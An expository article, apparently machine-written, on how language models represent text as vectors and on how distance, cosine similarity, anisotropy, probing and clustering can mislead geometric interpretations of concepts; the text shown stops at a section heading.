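# Geometric models of concepts and reasoning in language model embedding spaces

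## How a language model turns text into points in a space

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It works on numbers, so it first converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. Researchers therefore describe concepts as clusters, directions, regions or curves in the space, a model's answers to one question as groups of points, and a chain of reasoning as a path. One such idea is that reasoning that joins distant fields, such as medicine and law, moves from one cluster to another. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which vectors one looks at, because a model produces several kinds.

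### Where the spatial picture came from

The picture is older than language models. In the middle of the twentieth century, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed studying words through the contexts in which they occur. Their work led to the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, "cemetery" and "graveyard" both occur near "buried" and "funeral", even if they rarely appear in the same sentence. Counting each word's neighbours gives it a list of numbers, called a vector, and words with similar vectors lie close together. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, learned compact vectors of this kind from large bodies of text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, credit its inventors with the first evidence that relations between words appear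 as regular offsets between such vectors.

A second source is the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, who proposed in 2000 that concepts are regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities of things. Colour is the standard example, and *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) uses it to introduce the framework: hue, saturation and brightness give three axes, every shade is a point, and "red" is a region. (Gärdenfors also made a claim about the shape of such regions, that natural concepts are convex.)

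Unlike Gärdenfors's axes, the coordinates inside a language model have no meaning assigned in advance, because the model learns them in training. Ferrando and colleagues point out that in a purely linear network one can rotate all the intermediate vectors, build the reverse rotation into the next step, and get exactly the same output, so no single coordinate of such a vector has a particular meaning. The argument doesn't apply to neurons, the units just after a non-linear function, but it is a good reason to look for meaning in the arrangement of points before looking at single coordinates.

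### One sentence through a model

Take the unfinished sentence "The bank raised interest". A decent model should give "rates" a high probability as the next word.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually one token each. Longer words can be split, as in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), where "carefully" becomes "care", "ful" and "ly". The model then looks up each token in a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. A small model typically has about 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per row, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). A token's row is the same in every context, so the row for "interest" is the same in "She lost interest" as in "The bank pays interest". Many models also add a vector that marks the token's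 position.

Next come the layers, a dozen in the smallest version of the older model GPT-2 and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer changes the vector at every position in two ways. Its attention part gives every available position a weight, with the weights summing to one, and takes a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions. This is how information from "bank" can reach the vector at "interest". Its feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both results are additions:

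new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The running sum that passes up through the layers is called the residual stream.

In the models that generate text, attention reaches backwards only. The state at "interest" can draw on "bank", but the state at "bank" cannot draw on "interest", and it comes out identical whether the sentence goes on to loans or to a flooded river. A hidden state therefore reflects the text up to its own position and nothing after it. (Models such as BERT and RoBERTa, built for analysing text, let every position draw on both sides.)

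After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, here "interest", by a second table, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

A language model's prediction forms gradually across its layers, and how early it can be detected depends on the method used to read the hidden states. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) studied eight models from two families. Applying the final scoring step directly to intermediate hidden states, a method known as the logit lens, gave almost no sensible predictions until the last stretch of layers. With a trained correction at each layer, the model's eventual choice already ranked first at about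 20% of positions after the first layer. Lombardo and colleagues take this to mean that the information is present early in a form the final step cannot use. Part of the 20% may instead come from the correction itself, which can learn from its training text which word tends to follow which. Either way, information that one method fails to find in a hidden state may still be there.

### Four different things called "embeddings"

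The literature uses the word "embedding" for at least four objects.

| Object | Where it comes from | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Input-table vector | A row in the model's table of learned weights | One token, whatever the surrounding text |
| Hidden state | One layer's output at one position | A token in the light of the text before it (in BERT-like models, on both sides) |
| Pooled vector | A calculation over hidden states, such as their average | A word, a sentence, a document or a reasoning step |
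| Embedding-model output | A separate model with its own training for comparing texts | A whole text |

A finding about one of these need not hold for another, and there are concrete cases where it does not.

Input-table vectors do hold some meaning. They are weights, as *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) stresses, so any pattern among them is there regardless of the input. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) grouped the table vectors of RoBERTa-base, inspected the groups by hand and found a range of semantic information. But the table assigns vectors to tokens, and the same content can be split into different tokens. *TokDrift* (2025) tested this on computer code by changing names and spacing so that the tokeniser cut the code differently while its function stayed the same. At the input layer, the two versions had a cosine similarity of almost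 0, meaning that their vectors were nearly at right angles. The similarity rose in later layers.

A pattern found in the input table may not hold in the hidden states. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) gave GPT-2 three sets of 15 prompts and measured the length of the vectors for the tokens it then produced. One set asked for obscure technical combinations that the model had almost certainly never seen. In the input table, these prompts led to the longest vectors in all 20 repetitions (3.22 on average, against 3.11 for both other sets). In the last layer's hidden states, they led to the shortest in 19 of 20 (237, against 246 and 244). Korun suggests that obscure prompts elicit rare words, which have longer table vectors. He attributes the shorter hidden states to lower internal confidence, which is more of a guess. The study is small and uses an old model, and the hidden-state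 difference was statistically significant in only 4 of the 20 runs.

Training shapes the last layer's hidden states to predict the next token, which does not require a good summary of the text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *LLM-based Embeddings* with two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both end by reporting that something was "done". Just before that word, the likely continuations are much the same, so the two hidden states may lie close together even though the sentences have little in common. They also scored single layers on several tasks, using vectors from inside the attention step instead of hidden states, and found that the best layer differed from task to task.

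To get one vector for a whole text, researchers pool the hidden states of its tokens. They may keep only the last token's hidden state, which can draw on everything before it, or average over all tokens, or take the largest value in each coordinate. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers.

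No pooling rule is best in every setting. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models by how well a simple classifier could detect each concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. This small gap widened to between 0.04 and 0.11 on moderately difficult concepts. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that last-token pooling can be unstable in text-generating models. But in *M3DR* (2025), which concerns a document retrieval system, the last token scored 49.3 on a measure of ranking quality, while averaging the tokens scored 35.9. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that a retrieval system can learn to gather a summary at its final position, whereas the training of an ordinary language model does not particularly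 encourage this.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave 1,024 image captions to the model Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They checked whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. With the same model, layer and captions, agreement with the vision model was 0.184 for vectors averaged over the prompt and 0.410 for vectors averaged over the generated text, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

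Developers often build an embedding model from a language model by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes converting two small Romanian models by averaging the final hidden states, scaling the result to length 1, and retraining the entire network on text pairs. The new space reflects which texts were paired as related. According to *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026), this process discards the meaning that the original model's output space carried. Further training can change the geometry again, so *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) compares the spaces of one embedding model before and after training on 28 online communities. Clusters in an embedding model's output are therefore evidence about that model, but only weak evidence about how a different model that wrote the text arrived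 at its answer.

### Reading and changing the vectors

Much of the work on reasoning concerns the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so the chain is part of the computation and produces hidden states. To represent the chain as a path, researchers split the text into steps and compute one vector for each. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) then works with the differences between successive vectors, which represent the moves from one step to the next.

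Researchers test whether a vector carries some property by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes representations as input. For sentiment, they collect hidden states from positive and negative sentences, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. In the simplest case the probe is itself a vector *w*, and it scores a hidden state *h* by multiplying their corresponding coordinates and adding the results. High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain the information, but, as Ferrando and colleagues note, it doesn't show that the model uses it. A flexible probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representations, so careful researchers also train the probe on randomised labels as a baseline.

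To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the representation while the model runs. One kind of intervention adds or subtracts a vector. For example, subtracting enough of a "positive sentiment" direction from the hidden states makes the model write negative text. The other kind, activation patching, replaces a vector with its counterpart from a run on a different input. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing a single vector changes the model's prediction from "Italy" to "France". Both kinds can give misleading results, because an edit may put the model into a state that no real text would produce, and later layers sometimes compensate for the change, which hides the role of the part that was changed.

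The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this for truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they tested. They compared directions at an equal side effect on neutral text, so that no direction could do better merely by disturbing the model more. A good probe gives less weight to directions in which examples vary for unrelated reasons, which tilts it away from the line between the average positive and the average negative example. Steering worked better closer to that line. Agarwal similarly found that concepts a probe detected easily often barely changed the output when added to the hidden states.

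A sparse autoencoder starts from the hidden states alone, whereas probes and steering vectors start from a concept that the researcher has chosen. It is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more features than the space has dimensions, so the features overlap. The autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary with more vectors than the space has dimensions, and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation of the dictionary vectors. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each vector and try to name it. Ferrando and colleagues cite work in which the reconstruction error made up 1 to 15% of the variance, and other work in which it shifted the model's predictions much more than random noise did, so the dictionary may omit information that the model uses.

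### What to ask of a geometric picture

For each picture, we need to know exactly what it claims, what result would refute it, and whether the model uses the structure. For example, a claim that a model keeps medicine and law in separate clusters is incomplete unless it specifies the vectors, layer, pooling rule and distance measure. It also has to be tested against a rival explanation. Medical texts share a vocabulary, so if simple word counts separate the two fields just as cleanly, the clusters are little evidence that the model has a concept of medicine. Even if the clusters pass this test, the model may not use them to produce its answers, just as an accurate probe can pick up information that the model ignores. To find out, researchers have to move a hidden state from one cluster towards the other and check whether the answer changes as the picture predicts.

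## What distance and similarity between two points mean

Most geometric pictures of language models rely on an inference from "near" to "similar in meaning". Whether the inference holds depends partly on how one measures nearness. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the vectors instead. Multiply their corresponding coordinates and add the results, which gives the dot product, then divide by the two lengths:

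cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (length of u × length of v)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (1, 1) and (5, 5) have a cosine similarity of 1 even though they are 5.7 apart. In nearly all embedding models used for search, every vector has length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so ranking points from nearest to farthest gives the same order with either measure.

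### A shared offset makes unrelated texts look alike

Moving the origin can change the cosine similarity of two points, but not the Euclidean distance between them. The points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a dot product of 99 and each has a length of √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, and they point in almost the same direction. Subtracting the component they share, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases.

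Hidden states often have a shared offset of this kind. It makes the vectors point in similar directions, so even unrelated words have a high cosine, which researchers call anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it in three early models by averaging the cosine over random pairs of words from different contexts. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to nearly 1 in the last layer. If random pairs average 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the results for that layer.

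Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a few coordinates account for most of the average cosine between embeddings. They could measure each coordinate's contribution because the dot product is a sum over coordinates. In two late layers of the model XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates contributed more than 99%. Its average value in the last layer was 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08.

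Besides having a large average, these "rogue dimensions" can vary a lot from token to token, and subtracting the average doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose a model produces four points, (50, 1), (50, −1), (−50, 1) and (−50, −1). Their average is already (0, 0), yet (50, 1) and (50, −1) have a cosine of 0.999. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, here 50 and 1, turns those two points into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Standardisation subtracts the average and then divides by the standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity almost everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the average alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

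They also set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions. For these two models, an uncorrected cosine therefore mostly measured something the model barely used, often position or punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the very start of a text had an average cosine above 0.99 with each other, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

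### Causes and corrections

Later work has proposed several explanations for anisotropy. All of them may well be partly right, because some concern the input embedding table and others the hidden states.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) attributes the shift of the token table's vectors away from the origin to Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a model's weights. Suppose the next word in the training text is "rates". Training moves the vector for "rates" towards the current hidden state and moves every other token's vector away from that state, in proportion to the probability that the model gave that token. These movements add up to zero, so under the simplest training algorithm the average vector stays where it is. But Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens, so the movements no longer cancel and the average vector drifts away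 from the origin.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by altering Adam to give all tokens the same scaling. Models with 760 million parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens, predicted text about equally well with both versions (a loss of 2.85 with ordinary Adam and 2.86 with the altered version). But the correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity was 0.14 with ordinary Adam and 0.55 with the altered version. The gap was smaller in models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, where the correlation rose from 0.52–0.55 to 0.66–0.67. I think the smaller models are more instructive because their cosines differed greatly even though they predicted text almost equally well.

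*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports anisotropy in the hidden states of almost all the transformers examined, including models for data other than text, and links it to sharp attention, in which a position gives most of its weight to a few others. "Inherent" may be too strong, since Machina and Mercer, cited by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, found that large Pythia models had more evenly spread vectors than comparable models.

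Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, emphasize word frequency more. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the table vectors of frequent tokens stayed closer to their own average during training than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5. In the larger of two EuroBERT models, however, the correlation was slightly positive. They argue that this concentration hides the bends in the arrangement of points, and that training strengthens a few straight directions.

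Some anisotropy may be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) attributes extreme coordinates in the last layer of many modern models to a heuristic of predicting frequent words. These coordinates raise the scores of frequent words, and the remaining coordinates can outweigh them when a different word fits the context. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny effects that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in GPT-2 and XLNet, so such coordinates probably play different roles in different models. Bernas and colleagues also cite work showing that points cannot always be spread perfectly evenly and still form clusters.

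It is therefore better to measure how anisotropic a space is before correcting it. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs with known labels. It scored each model by the Spearman correlation between cosines and labels, which is 1 when both put the pairs in the same order. In nine models, a few directions held much of the variance. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised these models' average score from 0.324 to 0.417, while removing ten random directions had little effect. In the other ten models, where the variance was spread more evenly, the same step lowered the score by 0.014, presumably because their leading directions carry information about meaning. Newer models also differ in anisotropy. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B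 about 60 times more anisotropic than the next most anisotropic one.

### The choice of coordinates

Even without an offset, which of two points is nearer to a third can depend on the units of each coordinate. Let q = (1, 1), a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3). The cosine between q and a is 0.95 and between q and b is 0.89, so a is nearer to q. Multiplying the second coordinate of every point by 3 gives q = (1, 3), a = (2, 3) and b = (1, 9). The cosines are then 0.96 for a and 0.98 for b, so b is nearer.

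Euclidean distance has the same weakness. In the original coordinates, q is 1 away from a and 2 away from b. If we multiply the first coordinate by 3 instead of the second, the distance to a grows to 3 while the distance to b stays at 2, so b is now nearer by distance, although a is nearer by cosine.

A model's weights can compensate for such a change so that its output stays the same. Suppose the next layer computes a weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. Tripling h₂ and dividing w₂ by 3 leaves the sum unchanged. Stretching can change distances and angles, unlike the rotations described earlier for purely linear networks, which also leave the output unchanged. A claim about distances or angles may therefore depend on the choice of coordinates, and the same problem arises when concepts are treated as directions. Many real models limit this freedom by rescaling each hidden state before the next layer,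 because a simple change of weights generally can't undo a stretch applied before that step.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that training can leave the stretch undetermined. They studied linear recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item, such as a film, so that the dot product of the two predicts whether the user will choose the item. If A and B are the tables of learned vectors, the predictions depend only on the product ABᵀ. Multiplying each column of A by some number and dividing the matching column of B by the same number leaves this product and all the predictions unchanged, but can change the cosines between items.

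Whether training settles the matter depends on its penalty term, which discourages large values. One common objective is

minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where X records which users chose which items, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty falls on the product alone, so every stretch is an equally good solution. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, as if no two films had anything in common. Another gives quite different cosines with identical predictions. If the penalty is λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²) instead, it applies to the user and item vectors separately, a stretch changes its size, and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues note that unique cosines need not be the best ones for capturing similarity.

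Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items that belonged to five known groups. When the penalty was on the product, reasonable choices of stretch led to very different patterns of item similarity. Their proof covers only linear models. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but they don't show this. One remedy they suggest is to train directly on cosine similarity, so that training determines the angles. Much of the contrastive training of embedding models does this, so cosines in those models are more likely to be meaningful than cosines in ordinary language models.

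### Random vectors are nearly at right angles

Two random directions can easily be close to each other in a plane, but they almost never are in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between a random vector of length 1 and the first axis is the vector's first coordinate. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average is 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1, and every coordinate has the same distribution, so the average square of each is 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.71 in a plane and 1/64, or about 0.016, when d = 4,096.

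Intuition from low-dimensional spaces leads us to underestimate small cosines in high-dimensional ones. In a plane, about 47% of random pairs of vectors have a cosine above 0.1. In 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one random pair in a billion exceeds it. A cosine of 0.1 can therefore be strong evidence of a relation, even though the angle is still 84 degrees and looks almost perpendicular on a diagram. Nearly all pairs of random unit vectors in such a space are about √2 apart, so the nearest random neighbour is hardly nearer than the farthest. The superposition hypothesis relies on the same geometry, because overlaps between features can stay small when so many nearly perpendicular directions are available.

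The formula assumes that directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but the hidden states of real models are not. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues) estimates how many dimensions the hidden states of Llama-3-8B fill when the model answers exam questions. The method uses how quickly the distances from a point to its successive neighbours grow, which depends on the local dimension. The estimate was about 2.5 after the first attention step and peaked at 14 near layer 16. It reached 16.5 when the prompt included five worked examples, and 21 in a version of the model trained further on the task. All of these are far below the 4,096 coordinates of each hidden state. If vectors were spread evenly over 14 flat dimensions, random cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.27, so the formula's 0.016 could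 be much too small. The 0.27 is only a rough guide, because the hidden states may lie on a curved surface.

A better baseline is the cosine similarity of random pairs of texts, processed by the same model with the same layer and pooling rule. Parupudi found that two random sentences in GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.996, so a score of 0.99 for two related sentences would be below the average for random pairs. The random pairs should also resemble the texts under study. For example, a researcher testing whether two medical reports describe the same illness should compare them with other pairs of medical reports, because any two medical reports would look similar compared with random web pages.

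### Similar in what respect?

Cosine similarity gives two texts a single score, even though they can be similar in one respect and different in another. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" have the same topic and nearly the same words, but they contradict each other and would lead a doctor to different decisions. The same problem arises with single words. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, but they occur in similar contexts, so a method based on the distributional hypothesis tends to place them near each other.

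Cosine similarity sums contributions from each coordinate, so strong agreement on one can outweigh disagreement on another. Suppose one coordinate stands for topic and another for tone. A favourable review of a camera is at (3, 1) and an unfavourable review of it is at (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8, made up of 0.9 from topic and −0.1 from tone. A favourable text with no particular topic, at (0, 1), has a cosine of only 0.32 with the favourable camera review, so the two opposite reviews are much more similar by this measure than the two favourable texts.

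Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, break cosine similarity down by axis. They first use independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values vary independently, to replace the original coordinates with ones that people can interpret more easily. They then multiply the two vectors' normalized values on each axis. The products add up to the cosine, and each one measures how much meaning the vectors share along its axis. They also derive a test for which axes contribute more than expected by chance. A researcher can use this breakdown to see whether two texts are close because of their topic, their tone or something else.

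Logical relations are harder to capture with cosine. "A dog is running in the park" implies "An animal is outdoors", but not the other way round. Cosine gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot represent the difference. Parupudi tested two datasets that label a pair 1 if one sentence implies the other and 0 otherwise. In the crowded models, cosine scored 0.121 on these, compared with 0.496 on ratings of how similar two sentences are. This is consistent with cosine capturing topic better than truth. The results don't test negation directly, though, because the pairs labelled 0 include unrelated sentences as well as contradictions.

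### What one vector per text cannot represent

A search system based on embeddings stores one vector per document, computes a vector for the query, and returns the k documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query vector. Different queries call for different kinds of similarity, so the system has to group the same documents in many different ways. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many of these groups a d-dimensional space can produce.

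Suppose that for every possible set of k documents out of n there is a query that returns exactly that set. To allow for noise, every document in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ is a fixed margin. All vectors have length 1. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take two different sets, S and T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S.
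2. The query for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Adding these shows that the dot product of (query S − query T) and (document i − document j) is at least 4γ.
3. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart. The two queries must therefore be at least 2γ apart, or the dot product could not reach 4γ.
4. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in d dimensions, there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them.

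Writing C(n, k) for the number of sets of k documents, this gives

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and so d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Most web search systems use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

These are minimums, and the number of dimensions actually needed is higher. Weller and colleagues let an optimiser place the vectors freely, with no text involved, until every pair of documents had a query that retrieved it. For 100 documents this took more than 18 dimensions, while the bound gives 4. A curve fitted to small cases suggests that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for up to about 4 million documents and 4,096 for up to about 250 million, though this extrapolates far beyond those cases.

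The LIMIT dataset tests how well existing embedding models retrieve documents. It contains 50,000 short documents that list what a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents all come from the same set of 46, and nearly every possible pair from that set is the answer to a query. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. With only the 46 documents to search, the best model put fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly.

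The theorem alone doesn't explain these failures. The free optimiser fitted the 46-document version into just 12 dimensions, while the models tested had between 1,024 and 4,096 and still failed, so the cause must lie in how models learn to place texts. Unfamiliar content wasn't the main problem either, since training one model on similar examples with different likes raised the share of correct documents in its top ten from almost nothing to only 2.8%. Another fair objection is that no user needs every possible set of documents, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which sets a given model will miss. The theorem does establish that no single arrangement of points in a fixed number of dimensions can fit every notion of similarity once the collection is large enough.

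### Where similarity scores work

Despite these problems, embedding similarity is useful in practice, and LIMIT provides some evidence of this. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, came close to a perfect score on the original dataset. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 embedding model's by 38.9%. Most of the embedding models then did better than BM25, so their vectors evidently capture much meaning beyond shared words.

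Parupudi offers the broadest recent defence of cosine. In the ten well-spread models, which include most of the embedding models used for search, cosine reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.602 with the labels. Parupudi tried 18 other measures that need no training, including Euclidean distance and one that compares the rank order of the coordinates, and the best of them beat cosine by only 0.001 on average. In the nine crowded models, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055. The rank-based measure did well there because one huge coordinate counts only as the highest rank. The texts in the study are mostly short and in English, and a correlation of 0.602 leaves much disagreement with the labels, but the pattern held on all seven datasets.

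Agreement with human judgement also varies by word. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) that cosines between BERT's hidden states understate the similarity of frequent words, even after allowing for words with several meanings. Anisotropy makes unrelated words look too similar, but lowering all cosines to correct for this would understate the similarity of frequent words even more.

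Training for comparison usually produces a well-spread space, but not always. E5-Mistral, an embedding model trained with cosine, has a crowded space, while multilingual BERT, which had no such training, has a well-spread one. In both cases, Parupudi found that the geometry, rather than the type of training, predicted how well cosine would do. Research on concepts and reasoning mostly uses the hidden states of plain language models, and eight of the nine in the comparison had crowded spaces. Cosine's good record in search engines is therefore not a reason to trust it in this research without correction.

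## Clusters of concepts, and how to tell them from artefacts

A cluster is a group of points that are closer to one another than to the rest. Changing the points, the distance measure or the grouping method can produce different clusters from the same model. For example, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applied two grouping methods to a sample of 25,000 vectors, each representing a sentence from the agents' reasoning. K-means put every vector into one of 12 clusters. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions and can leave points unclustered, labelled 77.1% of the vectors as noise.

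### K-means on six points

K-means is probably the most widely used grouping method. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm then does the following:

1. Pick k starting centres.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

For example, suppose the algorithm divides the points A = (1, 1), B = (2, 1), C = (1, 2), D = (6, 5), E = (7, 5) and F = (6, 6) into k = 2 groups, with A and B as the starting centres. C is nearer to A, while D, E and F are nearer to B, so the first groups are {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}. The centres move to (1, 1.5) and (5.25, 4.25). B is now nearer to the first centre (its squared distance is 1.25, compared with 21.1 to the second), so it changes group. The centres move again, no other point changes group, and the algorithm stops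 with {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. Any other pair of the six points as starting centres gives the same result.

If the six points sit instead at the corners of a regular hexagon, there are no groups to find, but k-means still returns two clusters with k = 2 and three with k = 3. When k = 2, three ways of cutting the hexagon in half are equally good, and the starting centres determine which one the algorithm returns.

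A score for the quality of the clusters helps, but only with a baseline. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The average silhouette over all points is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for clusters that touch. The two groups of three score 0.82. The halves of the hexagon score 0.24, so a positive silhouette doesn't show that the data contain clusters.

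Researchers have three main controls for this problem. They can permute the data, for example by shuffling the values of each coordinate among the points, and check whether the same procedure finds equally good clusters. They can repeat the procedure with other starting points, samples or settings and check whether the clusters are stable. They can also compare the clusters with held-out labels, which were not used to find or select the clusters. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* compared its clusters with independently produced labels for what each sentence does in the reasoning. The agreement was only 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the study numbers its clusters instead of naming them after concepts.

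### Groups in the table of input tokens

Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, looked for groups among the input-table vectors of three language models: ALBERT (a small relative of BERT), T5 and Llama-3. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, with stronger links for closer neighbours. They then used the Louvain method, which searches for groups with more total link strength inside them than random links would produce. The number of groups isn't set in advance, but it depends on how many neighbours the researcher chooses to link each token to. ALBERT's 30,000 tokens fell into 8 groups with 100 neighbours per token, 133 groups with 75, and 8,626 with 6.

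The broad groups in ALBERT separated names, adverbs, word fragments and numbers. With 75 neighbours, names of people and names of places formed separate groups, and some groups corresponded to single countries. Khatir and colleagues compared these groups with public lists of names and places. Of the 946 tokens in the largest group of male names, 85% were on the lists, as were 87% of the 552 tokens in the largest group of female names.

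Khatir and colleagues' figures for smaller groups are less informative. In groups of names from particular countries, between 82% and 100% of the tokens were names, but they had first selected groups in which at least 70% of the tokens were common names. They therefore used the labels both to choose the clusters and to test them. The place names, for which they describe no such filter, matched less well, at 80% for the group of American places but only 41% for the German one. Part of the shortfall comes from the reference list, which assigned "Carolina" to Brazil, for example.

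Numbers also seem to be arranged in order within their groups. In the group of years from 1816 to 2021, 96% of the numbers were among the three nearest neighbours of both the number before and the number after. For the numbers from 300 to 400 the figure was 71%. (Khatir and colleagues also report a stricter score of 86% for years, which counts only the single nearest neighbour. This can't be right under their stated definition. The nearest neighbour of 1901 cannot be both 1900 and 1902, so at most about half of the years could pass.)

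Such groups can form without a modern language model. The same procedure found groups of names and places in GloVe, an older set of word vectors calculated from how often words occur together. Of GloVe's smallest groups, 69% had a counterpart in ALBERT. The distributional hypothesis predicts these groups, and they are weak evidence of anything more.

Khatir and colleagues also tested whether ALBERT needs the differences between vectors in the same group. They replaced each token's vector with the centre of its group and trained the model further on standard language tasks. Scores rose slightly on all eight tasks of one benchmark (from 0.827 to 0.849 for deciding whether one sentence implies another), but results on a second benchmark were mixed. These results don't establish that the groups contain everything the tasks require, because the additional training may have made up for much of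 the lost information. They also didn't try random groups of the same sizes, so the results don't show whether these particular groups matter.

### Categories that overlap and can still be told apart

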